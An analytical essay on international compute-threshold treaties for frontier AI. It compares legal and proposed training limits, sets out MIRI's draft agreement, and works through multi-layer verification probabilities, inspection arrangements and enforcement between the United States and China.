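Current laws use training-compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest of them to publish their safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Neither law bans training above a certain size.

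Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that do. One is MIRI's, and the other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Law or proposal | Lower threshold (FLOP) | What the lower threshold triggers | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duty to assess and reduce risks | None |
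| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | None |
| MIRI's draft | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | – | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Licence | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence | 10²⁷ |

Training Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta could repeat that run with a licence under the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, but the run would exceed the limit in Al Ramiah's proposal almost fourfold and the limit in MIRI's draft 38-fold. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of what the loosest bans allow. If the largest runs grew fivefold in the following year, they have already passed those bans' limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

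Miotti and Aguirre would also limit computing speed, at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The lower limit is much stricter than the 10²⁷ FLOP ban paired with it, because 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need eight years to reach that total. A speed limit is also easier to check, because inspectors can count the chips in a building before training starts, whereas a total builds up over months and may be spread over several sites.

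### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025 to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before the run started. Developers could keep running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

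Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. It would update its register of those clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

The figure of 16 comes from the time an unregistered cluster would need to break the ban. At 40% utilisation, using the common 16-bit format, 16 H100s perform:

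16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP at that speed takes:

10²⁴ / (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and 50% utilisation, which gives two years. Either estimate is a long time to spend on a model that would be out of date when finished. The draft also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, which the same 16 chips would reach in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. The registration rule therefore protects well against someone building a new model from scratch, but much less well against someone improving a model they have downloaded.

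Scher and colleagues propose such a strict limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and there may be no chance to correct a limit set too high. They chose a level slightly below that of leading models in August 2025, to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. They also argue that waiting makes verification harder. Once a model exists that can do harm or speed up AI research simply by running, inspectors have to check inference as well as training, which is far more intrusive.

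This last argument has become more pressing. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A limit on training alone does not stop existing models from doing such research, though the draft's separate ban on some kinds of research might.

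The draft attracts opposite objections, several of which Scher and colleagues raise themselves. Some readers will find it too harsh because it gives up benefits that better models might bring and restricts research, which Scher and colleagues agree is normally a bad idea. It also gives governments new powers to track researchers and computers. They answer this last objection by arguing that the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

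Others may find the draft too lenient, because it leaves the chips in place. A state that abandoned the agreement could start a forbidden training run within days, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing models.

The political objection is that neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. MIRI's draft could look unfair to either country. American companies could keep running models that China does not have, but the United States would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues count among the drawbacks.

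The low registration limit is the greatest difficulty for verification, because satellites cannot detect clusters of a few dozen chips. To find them, Scher and colleagues rely on domestic police, sales records and compulsory reporting. These tools could work well against a private company, but they offer little protection against a government that is itself hiding a cluster, because it also directs the police.

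### Six layers of evidence

No single check is reliable enough for an agreement between rivals, so Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They divide the verifier's job into four tasks. For declared work, it has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that they have the required properties. For undeclared work, it has to account for all use of known data centres and make sure that no hidden ones exist.

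The six proposed layers are security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer would have its own mechanism for each of the four tasks and, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

Baker and colleagues do not estimate how often each layer would catch a violation, but invented numbers show how the combination works. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of detecting a forbidden run, and the chances are independent. The run then escapes all six with a probability of:

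0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Six mediocre checks would add up to one very good one if they failed independently, but some of them probably share weaknesses. The readings from taps and sensors may go to similar trusted clusters for analysis, where one software flaw could make both unreliable. A government could also weaken three checks at once by picking a small, loyal team and isolating it from everyone else, which would make whistleblowing less likely, interviews less useful and spying harder.

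In the worst case, the three technical layers always fail together and so do the three that depend on people. There are then really only two checks, and the chance of escape is:

0.5² = 25%

A shared weakness does not have to be that severe to matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the cheating state has found a way around everything, and that the layers are otherwise independent. The chance of escape is then:

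0.05 + 0.95 × 0.016 ≈ 6.5%

Adding a seventh or an eighth layer would barely help, because the result cannot fall below 5%. Making the layers differ would help more, for example by having separate teams build the taps and the sensors.

A cheat's chance of escaping detection also depends on the route it takes. Taps and sensors in declared buildings cannot detect chips in a hidden one, and smuggled chips may lack working security features. If only the three layers that depend on people apply, the chance of escape is 12.5% when they fail independently and 50% when they fail together.

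These differences could decide whether a deal is possible. In an example from Coe and Vaynman's model, doubling the value of the weapon raised the detection rate required for a deal from about a third to nearly nine in ten. A monitoring system that gave a violator a 25% chance of escaping detection would meet the first requirement but not the second.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer raised a false alarm about an honest state in 5% of years, at least one of the six would do so in about a quarter of years. The parties have to decide in advance whether a single alarm justifies an inspection or whether two layers must raise one. Requiring two alarms makes false accusations rarer but loses some of the protection that the extra layers provided.

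### What the parties could verify today

Harack and colleagues assessed five families of agreement, both as things stood in mid-2025 and after five years of serious effort:

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
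| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and stopping dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could verify in 2025 depend little on chip monitoring. In a joint project, for example, members can see what happens to their contributions, as they could in the European Coal and Steel Community after the Second World War. Sharing knowledge or chips is politically feasible only if the sender accepts the risk of misuse.

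Harack and colleagues based these ratings on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties might have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about data centres mainly because of devices placed beside the chips, which they think engineers might design, build and install in as little as several months. That timeline seems doubtful, since Cankaya's team has so far only simulated its network device, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of such a system.

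The "yes" rating for data centres is also more convincing for declared sites than for hidden ones. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to limit undeclared activity, and these work less well on smaller sites. The rating is therefore plausible for an agreement whose limit is high enough that breaking it takes a large building, but not for one with a limit as low as MIRI's.

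Harack and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about the politics because negotiators have so much to trade. They can vary which stages of AI development the rules cover, how soon after the event inspectors get evidence, where the checking equipment is located and whether older chips are exempt. A military that refuses live monitoring might accept checks delayed by several months. This flexibility helps only governments that want a deal, and Harack and colleagues say that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

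A joint US-Chinese paper is modest evidence that experts in both countries can at least agree on what to study. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. They describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and audits seem to belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second, and monitoring of chips and data centres to the third. Shih and colleagues do not propose a treaty. They say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

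### First steps

Governments could begin some of the work before agreeing on any limit. Harack and colleagues suggest that states expand their tracking of chips and chip-making equipment, and keep AI data centres apart from sensitive military equipment. Keeping them apart is cheap to do now and would make later inspections much less threatening. Scher and colleagues also suggest exchanging the locations of large data centres, setting up hotlines between the American and Chinese governments, and funding trial verification projects that use satellite images and public records.

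IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the necessary technical skills together. These steps do not require either side to admit inspectors to a secret site.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* argues for starting with a system that everyone knows is incomplete. If inspectors already have legal authority, trained staff and a record of routine visits, governments can close the gaps quickly once they want to. An incomplete system might, for example, cover only declared clusters above 100,000 H100s and require only a chip count. It would catch few cheats, but it would give both countries practice in escorting inspectors and settling disputes over access, and any sensors they installed could collect the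 long baseline recordings that later monitoring needs.

### Who would run the system

MIRI's draft combines direct inspection between rivals, as in the American-Soviet missile treaties, with an international agency like the one for civilian nuclear plants. A technical body would run inspections and keep the registers, under a council that would at first include only the United States and China. Both countries would also continue their own intelligence work and receive everything the technical body collects.

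This last provision may reassure two suspicious governments, but it is hard to reconcile with the need for secrecy. Developers would have to give the technical body copies of a model in training on request. Under another article, states would not gain access to models they did not train. The draft does not explain how the technical body could keep a model from the two governments while passing on all the information it receives.

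*Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside two Chinese regulators, neither of which is independent of the Communist Party. This suggests that competent local bodies can support outside inspectors without being independent. But these inspections cover civil nuclear power, and a leading AI laboratory would be a far more sensitive site.

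AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working beside laboratory and data-centre staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. That is plausible for a declared site. For suspected hidden sites, MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, in which the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search vehicles leaving the site, which is sensible because a forbidden cluster might be small enough to fit in a van.

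But a challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member. If China suspected a hidden cluster in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by voting against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two cannot use that rule, so the draft is weakest when the two most important parties suspect each other.

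### After a violation

The same veto applies when the council decides whether someone broke the rules. If it can agree, it may demand closer monitoring, order the offender to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyberattacks on a training run to air strikes on a data centre. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence may also take such action alone, and the council reviews it afterwards. Between the United States and China, enforcement would therefore ultimately rest on much the same threat of sabotage that exists without a treaty, but with better evidence of violations.

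A state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, long enough for a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s to perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ useful operations, 17 times MIRI's limit. An operator that switched such a site to training or sent inspectors home would probably be detected within hours. Governments would have no time to negotiate a response, so they would need to settle one beforehand. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) recommends a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other.

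Scher and colleagues describe several possible restraints that they left out of the main draft. Both countries could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. North Korea is a discouraging precedent, because it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite years of United Nations sanctions.
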